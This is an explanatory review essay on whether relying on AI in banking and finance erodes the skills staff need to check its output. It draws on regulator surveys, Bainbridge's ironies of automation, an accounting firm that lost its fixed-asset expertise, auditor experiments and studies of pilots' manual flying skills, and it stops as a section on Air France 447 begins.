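# Does AI in finance erode the expertise needed to supervise it?

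## What supervising AI in finance requires, and how the ability could be lost

Banks, brokers and asset managers use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work that analysts and clerks used to do. Language models summarise company filings and draft research notes. Scoring models rank loan applicants by their likelihood of default, trading algorithms choose when and how to place orders, and monitoring software flags payments that look like fraud or assembles the daily report on a bank's exposures. In most of these uses, a person still reads the output and is responsible for it. This review protects the firm only if that person can tell when the output is wrong. Writers on automation have argued since the 1980s that people lose this ability when a machine does the work for them.

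### Who uses AI in finance, and who checks it

The newest official figures come from the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope changed between rounds, so the trend is approximate. Adoption is similarly high in Japan, where more than 90% of financial institutions use generative AI, the kind that produces text or code, according to a Bank of Japan survey reported in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026).

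Firms can use AI without delegating decisions to it. In Britain 105 firms also answered detailed questions about AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Four in five had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

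The largest firms set a similar limit on AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. In lending, accounting advisers interviewed in Lugo's *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) described banks giving AI the routine work on a loan file while people decide how much money to set aside for bad loans.

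Much therefore depends on the people who check AI's output, whom financial firms usually organise into three lines of defence. The first is business staff, such as traders, loan officers and research analysts, who use the output and are responsible for the risk it creates. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits, test models and challenge the business staff. The third is internal auditors, who examine whether the other two do their jobs. Financial rules also impose legal duties of oversight.

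A loan officer sees the individual file, a risk officer mostly sees samples and totals, and an auditor sees procedures and records. If the loan officer misses an error that looks odd only to somebody who knows the borrower, the second and third lines will probably miss it too. The lines are also less independent than they look on an organisation chart, since many risk officers learned their trade in the business and may now read reports that AI prepared.

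### Noticing, diagnosing and intervening

Oversight competence is the ability to notice that an AI output is wrong, work out why, and correct or stop it in time. Suppose an AI system writes in a credit memo that a company's debt is three times its annual earnings. The true figure is five times, but the system counted the profit from selling a factory as ordinary earnings.

To notice the error, the loan officer needs to know roughly what the figure should be. Someone who has read many accounts from that industry may find three times earnings suspiciously low for a company that has just asked its lenders for more time. To diagnose the error, the officer must know how accountants calculate the number and have the patience to trace it back to the factory sale. To intervene, the officer must recalculate the ratio, hold up the loan, and check whether the system made the same mistake in other files.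 Intervening takes skill, but also time and the authority to stop a transaction that colleagues want to close.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An experienced lender may sense that a memo is wrong without knowing where the software made the mistake. A model specialist who understands the software may not notice that a figure is implausible. So a test of whether reviewers spot errors covers only part of what a firm relies on them to do.

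### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation erodes these abilities. Bainbridge wrote about operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She divided the work left to the operator into monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it, and she distinguished the knowledge needed for diagnosis from the manual skill needed to bring a process back under control. The division into noticing, diagnosing and intervening closely follows hers.

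In her account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. Because the easy parts of the job are automated, the operator no longer gets the practice that made the hard parts manageable.

Skill then declines without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after their own has declined.

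Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge held that they develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

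Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. A person who must suddenly take over from a machine lacks this knowledge and acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was hard, and cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

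Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer weighs more factors, and faster, so the operator cannot follow it step by step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to check the result. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training the human.

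Not all of this applies to banks. A credit officer usually has hours or days to act, while a plant operator has minutes, so the fine timing of manual control hardly matters outside trading. Opening, reading and signing a file is also different from watching a dial that never moves, so we cannot assume that the half-hour limit is the same for office work. Some AI outputs are also easy to check. Anyone with the accounts can recompute a debt ratio, but nobody can confirm an estimated chance of default until years of repayments have come in.

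The argument about knowledge seems to apply better to finance. Judging a borrower depends on remembering past cases and finding out how they ended, and lenders get that feedback slowly even when they make every decision themselves. Still, Bainbridge supported her reasoning with scattered studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose, or how fast.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and makes the stronger claim that overseeing an automated system degrades the abilities needed to oversee it. It is a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns programmers, writers and other users outside finance. It makes the mechanism plausible for a bank but does not show how large the effect is there.

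### Why a competent person might still miss the error

Lost skill is one of several reasons a reviewer might approve a bad output. Each reason needs a very different remedy, and a firm that retrains reviewers whose only problem was overwork will waste its money.

Deskilling, or skill erosion, means losing a skill because a machine now does the work. Bainbridge used "deskilling" to describe a job that automation had reduced to monitoring, though the worker in that job may keep the skill for a while. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people used to learn it, which is the worry about junior bankers. A veteran who has lost a skill may need only practice to recover it, but a newcomer would have to learn it for the first time.

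Automation bias and automation complacency can also affect people whose skill is intact. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a loan officer sees in the borrower's accounts that sales are collapsing but accepts the AI's favourable rating anyway. Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right, as when a loan officer never opens the accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own.

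Overload is a more ordinary explanation. A reviewer may know what to look for but lack the time to look. AI agents make this worse by producing long records of plans, intermediate results and calls to other software, often faster than anyone can read them. They may also ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The burden of checking is an old problem. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

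Finally, the control itself may be badly designed. A screen may show a credit score but not the data behind it. A system may display a warning that users can dismiss when the firm needed a hard block, which is an automatic limit users cannot override. A reviewer may see the problem but have no authority to stop the transaction. Bainbridge described a case in which an automatic controller keeps compensating for a fault, which hides the fault until nobody can contain it.

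Dependence on outside suppliers makes such problems more likely in finance. Even a skilled reviewer cannot inspect evidence that the supplier does not provide. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents in the British survey said limited transparency into external AI systems constrained their adoption. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网.

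All six causes lower the catch rate, the share of an AI's errors that a human reviewer detects, so a low catch rate does not show which cause is responsible. Unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off, is more informative because it is poor in cases of deskilling and never-skilling but should be adequate in the other four.

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
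|---|---|
| Deskilling | With the AI off, the person does worse than in their own earlier tests on comparable files |
| Never-skilling | With the AI off, the person does worse than earlier recruits did at the same stage, and has never done better |
| Automation bias | The person answers correctly alone, but gives the wrong answer after seeing the AI's, with the contrary evidence in view |
| Automation complacency | The reviewer skips source documents, more so after a long run of correct outputs, and catches the errors when told to expect some |
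| Overload | The same person catches more errors with fewer files or more time |
| Poor control design | The same person catches or stops more errors after a change to the screen, the alerts or their authority, with workload and training unchanged |

These tests are harder to run than they look in a table. To show deskilling, a firm needs a measurement of skill from before it adopted the AI, which it cannot collect afterwards. People also concentrate when they know they are being tested, which can completely hide complacency. And doing a task well is not quite the same skill as finding a fault in fluent, finished work, so someone who does the task well without AI may still miss faults, even when reviewing attentively.

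The causes can also reinforce one another. An overloaded reviewer checks less, so they get less practice and may eventually lose the skill. A reviewer who has lost it has a fairly good reason to defer to the AI.

### What bankers and academics warned of in 2026

People in the industry began to voice these worries openly in 2026, mostly about inattention. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business argued that a reviewer who finds nothing wrong day after day will tune out, even if the rare error is very expensive. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, thought AI output had become so good that people might not verify it as they should, and said the danger was managers "outsourcing judgement they are accountable for". The consultant Leigh Coney added that experts judge work partly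 by how it looks, so a professional tone and a plausible conclusion can satisfy them before they analyse anything. Hall also saw a problem with checking that takes too long, since an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes saves nothing if a person then needs 11 hours to verify them.

When the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% "shadow AI". The poll's definition of automation bias, a tendency to defer to algorithms instead of exercising independent judgement, is loose enough to include complacency. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, linked deference to incentives, since staff under pressure to work fast will probably agree with the AI.

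Thomas (2026), in *Banking has an AI blind spot*, complained that banks often neglect basic banking education, from new employees up to the board, while they rush to adopt AI. By contrast, bankers told the American Bankers Association, the US industry's trade body, that avoiding AI altogether would erode internal expertise and leave banks more dependent on vendors (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). These are all opinions, and the poll recorded bankers' fears but did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

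### A worked example

Whether a weaker reviewer does any harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an analyst working without AI makes errors in 10 of 100 credit files, and the AI makes errors in 4. One reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and another catches a quarter. Then the market becomes unlike anything in the AI's training data, and the AI makes errors in 20 files out of 100.

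| Errors left in 100 files | Familiar market | Unfamiliar market |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst without AI | 10 | 10 (assumed) |
| AI with no reviewer | 4 | 20 |
| AI with a reviewer who catches half | 2 | 10 |
| AI with a reviewer who catches a quarter | 3 | 15 |

In the familiar market, the AI with even the weaker reviewer leaves far fewer errors than the analyst working alone, so a firm could lose half of its reviewers' catch rate and still be better off than without the AI. In the unfamiliar market, the AI with the weaker reviewer leaves 15 errors, more than the analyst alone, and with the stronger reviewer it leaves as many as the analyst. Because the weaker reviewer misses three quarters of the AI's errors, that combination leaves fewer errors than the analyst only if the AI errs in fewer than about 13 files per 100.

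The decline would also be hard to see as it happened. In ordinary times, the two reviewers' results differ by only one file in a hundred. Assuming each catch is independent, the weaker reviewer will catch two or more of the four errors in about a quarter of batches by luck. A manager who looked at one such batch would mistake the weaker reviewer for the stronger one.

Over time, though, the weaker reviewer with AI makes more errors in total than the unaided analyst only if over 58% of all files come from unfamiliar markets. A case against weak review therefore has to rest on how much damage the errors do. Mistakes that occur together, in a market where many borrowers are failing at once, may do more damage than the same number spread over quiet years.

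The numbers are invented and depend on several simplifications. Each reviewer's catch rate stays the same in both markets, although in practice it might rise as errors become more frequent or fall because the new errors look strange. Reviewers never turn a correct file into a wrong one. Every error costs the same, and review time costs nothing.

The most important assumption is that the unaided analyst still errs in only 10 files when the market changes. Unfamiliar markets are hard for people too, and if the analyst's errors rose to 15, the weaker reviewer with AI would do no worse. The figure of 10 also depends on having an analyst who can still do the work alone. After years of approving AI output, the firm may not have one. Switching the system off would then leave it with more than 10 errors, or with files that nobody can complete. One accounting firm faced this difficulty when it withdrew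 software its staff had long relied on.

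## Accountants who could not work without their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European company, under the pseudonym AccComp, with nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units does the accounting for other companies, including energy producers that own a lot of expensive equipment. For seven years, AccComp relied on a specialised program for one difficult part of this work, accounting for fixed assets. When it withdrew the program in 2015, accountants responsible for the task found that they could not do it by hand.

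### What the software did

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the price of a fixed asset over its life instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is set in Finland, where a company may depreciate the same asset by one amount in its accounts and another in its tax return.

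Suppose a company's accounts spread the €100,000 cost of a machine evenly over ten years, while the tax rules allow it to deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. In the first year, the tax deduction is €25,000, which is €15,000 more than the €10,000 charge in the accounts. In the second year, the deduction is €18,750, and the total difference grows to €23,750. From the fifth year, the tax deduction is smaller than the charge in the accounts, so the total difference begins to shrink. Somebody has to record this difference every year for every asset. Otherwise, the accounts and the tax forms stop matching, and after several years it is hard to find out where the mismatch began.

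The law and the tax authority's instructions give little practical help with depreciation, and the rules change often, so accountants learn mainly by doing it. Even so, a director at the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that every accountant should in principle be able to handle depreciation.

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of the work by hand. Then the firm bought a program that the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program calculated the figures for both purposes, reconciled them, and produced a report laid out like the tax authority's form. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. It also provided explanations that accountants could paste into their replies to tax officials' questions.

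As a precaution, the firm appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. The program also had a help function that showed how it had arrived at a figure, but the accountants rarely opened it. One of them, called Amy in the study, often stopped listening in internal training because she assumed the software had already dealt with the new rules. The accountants also sent the program's reports to the tax authority without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

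### How the loss came to light

In 2015 senior managers replaced several systems with one standard accounting platform. It had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much work FAMSyst had been doing. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) report that the accountants could not list the features they needed, because they did not know all the steps the old program had carried out. The planners left out a supposed "luxury feature" that turned out to allocate the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The key user disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and left the company soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise.

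Nobody made the allocations by hand. Some months after the change, clients and the tax authority started asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. The two published descriptions of the case give different dates. According to the earlier one, the firm had used the program for over a decade and the allocations were missing for two years.

AccComp's accountants could not correct the figures themselves, so the firm had to bring in consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who traced the differences back in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures from then on, and one accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not fixed them. The researchers did not estimate the damage in money. The staff faced extra work and uncertainty, and their team leader, called John, remembered "really excruciating times". One accountant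 who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets and was unhappy about it.

Carol, the head of the unit, knew the task well. When she asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. For supervision, this is more worrying than slow work with a spreadsheet. A reviewer does not need to produce a figure as quickly as the software, but a reviewer who knows only which program produced it cannot judge whether it is right.

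The accountants then had to learn, or relearn, the task. They could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they worked out its rules by comparing its figures with their own calculations. They studied the tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for one another. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skill was clearly improving. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again in the new system.

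It helped that FAMSyst followed fixed rules. The same inputs gave the same outputs, so old results were a reasonable guide to the method. A bank that lost access to a language model would find it much harder, if not impossible, to work out from old credit memos how the model had judged borrowers.

### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of feedback loops, a technique from system dynamics. The diagram starts with a task that people find burdensome. They can ease the burden by doing the task attentively until they become good at it, which takes a long time, or by giving it to software, which helps at once. Each response forms a balancing loop, meaning that it reduces the burden that prompted it.

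Because the software works, people become complacent and gradually give up the habits that kept them skilled. The researchers found three such habits in the interviews.

| Habit | Work by hand | What FAMSyst provided | What accountants gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the activity | Calculating depreciation and tracking the differences | The calculations and allocations | Following how the figures came about |
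| Upkeep of knowledge | Learning and interpreting new tax rules | Automatic updates | Keeping up with the rules |
| Checking of outputs | Examining reports before filing them | Finished reports and prepared answers | Questioning the reports |

As people's skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. The researchers call this a reinforcing loop.

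Managers also reinforce the loss of expertise. Accountants who spend less time on fixed assets have more time for other work, and the unit performs better as a result. Managers see the improvement and no sign of harm, so they do not insist on training. At AccComp, only the key user had to attend outside courses, and nobody tested what the other accountants still knew. John admitted that managers had not recognised the risk, since "all was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use".

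Nothing in the daily work would have corrected them. Tax officials and auditors did not complain about the reports, and FAMSyst had eliminated errors that used to be frequent. In an interview for Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* (2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said the system was in a way "too perfect". To find out whether the accountants could still do the task, a manager would have had to take the program away for a while, and there seemed to be no reason to do that.

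Accountants could learn from the explanations in the help function. But the researchers think that just having the explanations available reassured accountants who never read them, because they could look up an answer if they needed it. The supplier's telephone support and training courses had a similar effect.

Bainbridge mostly argued that skill declines when people do not practise. The AccComp study adds that people may also stop reading and checking, even though they could continue while the software runs. It also suggests that complacency can turn into deskilling over the years, so a bank whose reviewers are inattentive but still competent could be seeing an early stage of the same process.

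### Was the software still worth having?

John, the accountants' manager, had overseen the introduction of FAMSyst. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that he still considered the software highly beneficial, even after the trouble that followed, and thought complacency had caught his team off guard.

In the 2018 account, the manager said automation was "the way to go" because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin, and manual work on fixed assets took up nearly all of that profit. He was frustrated that the firm had dropped FAMSyst without an equivalent replacement. He also called the change a good "return to the roots", because staff who understood the work could tell when software miscalculated.

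These views are compatible. FAMSyst saved time and prevented errors for years, and the lost skill became a serious problem only when AccComp withdrew the program with little preparation. If AccComp had kept it, the loss might never have done much harm, but the firm would have depended on one supplier and would have struggled to notice if an update introduced a mistake.

### How much one firm can show

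The researchers found the problem by accident in November 2016, while interviewing 13 people at AccComp about automation in general. Three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with fixed assets. The researchers followed this up, and by September 2020 they had conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the software supplier and one at the national association. They avoided the term "skill erosion" until an interviewee raised it, and they checked their interpretation with the main interviewees. Later they showed their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the model useful. This makes the model plausible for other companies, but it doesn't test whether the loops operate as drawn.

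Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had measured their skill before, during or after their use of FAMSyst, so the study relies on what people remembered, in some cases years later. Someone who has just had a bad year with spreadsheets may well overestimate how easily they once managed without the software.

Some of the accountants may have had little manual skill to lose. Amy and another accountant, Mary, joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived, and the 2018 account describes one accountant who had never done the task by hand. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Sue is a better example of deskilling. She had been at the firm for 15 years when the researchers first met her and had extensive experience with fixed assets, yet she too said she was uncertain how to do the task once the automation was gone.

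The badly planned change of systems explains part of what happened, since even a skilled accountant might miss a step if nobody mentions that the new software leaves it out. But it does not explain why the accountants needed outside consultants to correct the figures after they knew what was missing.

FAMSyst differed from current AI mainly in that it was rule-based and hardly ever failed, so the accountants had almost no errors to catch. The case is therefore evidence that they performed poorly without the software, but it provides little direct evidence of how well they could catch its errors. Generative AI's mistakes are less predictable, which might keep reviewers more alert than the accountants were, although a mistake in fluent text is also harder to see than a wrong total.

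With newer software, a firm could lose a reliable tool without deciding to give it up. Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, told Athow that a prompt that has worked for a long time can stop working when the supplier changes the underlying model.

### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers had a theory about such cases long before the AccComp study. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998, when the large accounting firms had almost entirely abandoned expert systems, an earlier generation of AI that they had promoted a decade before. The theory concerns professionals who use software to help them make decisions, especially auditors, who examine companies' accounts and give an independent opinion on them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) sets out the theory's eight original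 propositions beside a revised version.

Four propositions concern who relies on a decision aid. The first is that, among people with little to moderate experience, those with the least rely on it most. The other three are that experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the system, and when it works in a similar way to them.

Arnold and Sutton also predicted that a novice using a system built on expert knowledge would be more likely to make a poor decision, because the novice may enter the wrong information and cannot tell whether the reply is reasonable. They expected an expert who relies on the same system to decide better than before. The expert would exchange views with it as an "electronic colleague" while keeping some control of the decision.

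The remaining two predictions are that continued use deskills the auditor in the area the system covers, and that a profession's knowledge grows more slowly if the whole profession uses such systems for a long time. Arnold and Sutton also count a newcomer's failure to develop a skill as deskilling, so the first prediction covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it, which a bank would want to treat as separate problems.

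Research supports the short-term predictions fairly well. Sutton and colleagues review a study of insolvency professionals in which an intelligent system made novices' decisions more biased, while experts used its advice to moderate their usual biases. In an experiment by Seow (2011), people used software to assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent error and fraud. One version required them to answer a fixed list of questions, while another showed a similar list but let them note strengths and weaknesses freely. People who had to answer the fixed list were more likely to miss weaknesses it did not mention.

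Users may not feel less capable. Sutton and colleagues also cite interviews at a large audit firm in which junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors, because the new system made the tasks so easy.

### Experiments on auditors without their aids

The long-term prediction is harder to test, since researchers cannot easily assign auditors to different software for six years. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, instead compared auditors at three major international firms whose software already gave differing amounts of help with decisions. They asked the auditors to list, without the software, the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Auditors who normally used a system with little decision support listed more of the relevant risks.

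The participants were not beginners. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) gives their average experience as about six years. But Dowling and colleagues, who called their study exploratory, did not assign participants to firms. The firm with the less helpful software might also have hired different people, trained them differently or made them write such lists more often. Noticing that a particular client's accounts are wrong also takes more than knowing the usual risks in an industry.

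Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared two audit firms, one with highly formalised procedures and one that left more to the auditor's judgement. As Arnold and colleagues describe the results, auditors from both firms did equally well on two simple tasks, but those from the more formalised firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm just had weaker staff, they might have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those were so easy that almost everyone got them right. The results are consistent with the worry that structured systems leave people able to do routine work but less able to handle unusual cases.

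A 2008 experiment by McCall, Arnold and Sutton compared novices who learned with a knowledge management system, a searchable store of the information needed for the task, with novices who used manual materials. Those with the system performed better while they had it, but significantly worse after the researchers removed it. This is some of the clearest evidence on never-skilling in the accounting literature, although the experiment covered only beginners over a short period and cannot show what happens to experts.

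*Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012), a qualitative study, found strong support for a link between lower auditor knowledge and how much routine and time-consuming work the aid did, how dependent the auditor was on it, and how long the auditor had used it. Qualitative evidence cannot establish whether the aid caused the gap in knowledge or whether auditors who knew less came to depend on it more.

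Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) also cite more favorable findings. Sayed found no deskilling among employees who used enterprise software to run business processes. Orellana found that people who lost knowledge of the task gained knowledge of the system, which helped their performance. That trade may be acceptable for most of the working week, but knowing how to operate the system is a poor substitute for knowing the task when someone has to judge whether the system is wrong.

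The design of the aid seems to matter too. Arnold and colleagues gave 67 novice accounting professionals three days of training, in which each worked through six simulated client engagements with one of four versions of a system. The versions differed in whether the screens followed the way experts organise their knowledge, and whether explanations appeared automatically or only on request. Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations helped the novices organise their own knowledge more like experts. Because all four groups used a system, the experiment could not show whether any of them learned more than they would have without one.

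### Tests with newer AI

Few recent experiments with auditors test whether relying on AI erodes their skills. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment that gave some auditors generative AI for a series of fraud-risk tasks. Novices with the AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with the AI did best. The result is a good argument for using AI in this work. But the experiment measured how novices performed with the AI, and a firm still needs to know what they could find alone after relying on it for several years.

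Auditors sometimes trust AI too little. In two experiments reported by Gies College of Business (2026), auditors who felt that their own AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted advice from specialists who used AI, even when the advice was good. According to the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the participants were highly experienced and largely ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. These results do not conflict with the AccComp findings, because AccComp's accountants trusted software that had given correct results for years, whereas these auditors were judging unfamiliar advice. But a supervisor who rejects sound output is also performing badly, and a firm that measured only the share of errors caught would miss this.

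Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose experiments that come closer to the question. Junior auditors would either work on a bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans that may not be repaid, or prompt generative AI to do the task. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and give them a short reasoning test. A second experiment would compare the quality of more senior auditors' judgement on a later task. The researchers predict that handing the first task to AI will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their later judgement. The proposal contains no results, and even if the prediction is right, the drop in motivation could last less than a day. To find out whether auditors lose skill over years of using generative AI, researchers would have to test the same people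 repeatedly without it.

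## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Researchers can switch off the automation in a flight simulator and test a pilot's skills without it. Nobody at AccComp ran such a test before the software was gone, so aviation has much better measurements of lost skill than accounting does.

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer follows the route that the pilots entered before departure, and a warning system watches for instrument failures. Pilots can also fly by hand using a flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that shows them which way to steer. This exercises their manual skills but leaves much of the mental work to the computer.

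### What experienced pilots could still do

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew with a second pilot, who worked for the researchers and did routine jobs on request but never pointed out a problem.

The pilots first flew a programmed route by hand. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. On arrival at the airport, pilots using the autopilot missed 8% of the speeds and 2% of the altitudes. With neither autopilot nor flight director, they missed 15% and 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12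 of 32 speeds. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both aids off, so Casner and colleagues considered these skills rusty but mostly intact.

The pilots did much worse at navigation, for which they had to use radio beacons instead of the flight management computer and its map. All had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. They evidently remembered how to work the radio, but had more difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

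The last test comes closest to supervising an AI, because the pilots received wrong information without any warning. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system. They then made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and finally corrupted every airspeed reading in the cockpit.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
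|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Wrong airspeed everywhere | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots were still very good at noticing that something was wrong. They were less consistent at diagnosing the problem, and often did so too late to help. At least nine pilots identified the altimeter fault but still left their altitude. When the airspeed indication failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, but the others set it off between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

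They also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences between pilots. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let it run unattended. This is close to what happened to AccComp's accountants. But the study tested only 16 people on one day, so some pilots may always have been less attentive than others.

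No one knew how well these pilots had navigated before they relied on the computer, either. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe partly fills this gap. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, calculating and recognising abnormal situations. However, they had not flown at all during those four months, whereas airline pilots at least watch the automation work.

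### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 pilots from one airline a harder handling task in a Boeing 737 simulator. With one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, they had to approach through cloud in a crosswind, and then climb away because they could not see the runway.

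An examiner rated 78% of the pilots at the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but weak. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and put all but one in the same category. None of the pilots had failed the routine licence check they had taken immediately beforehand.

Total flying hours did not predict performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after Ebbatson allowed for total hours. Recent practice thus accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation between pilots, even though it ranged fairly narrowly, from no such approaches to ten. Pilots who had spent more years on older, less automated aircraft made more economical control movements in parts of the exercise, but did not fly more accurately.

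We should be a little cautious about these correlations, because Ebbatson compared dozens of measures and some would look significant by chance. Pilots who handle the aircraft well may also choose to fly by hand more often when they can. Still, 77% of the pilots thought that flying automated aircraft had made their handling worse. The accountants at AccComp, by contrast, did not suspect that their skills had declined until they lost their software.

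*Flying the Needles*, a study of pilots flying instrument landings by hand, also found that recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. Long-haul pilots did worse, as one would expect of people who fly many hours but make few landings.

This seems to contradict the finding that hand-flying lasts. Part of the reason may be that the researchers measured it differently. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, while Ebbatson also measured small variations in speed and control movement, with an engine out. A pilot's handling can get rougher for quite a while before it produces an error of 300 feet. So hand-flying and thinking skills both fade, but the thinking skills, which are the ones a credit analyst or risk officer needs, appear to fade sooner and with worse results.

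### Air France 447

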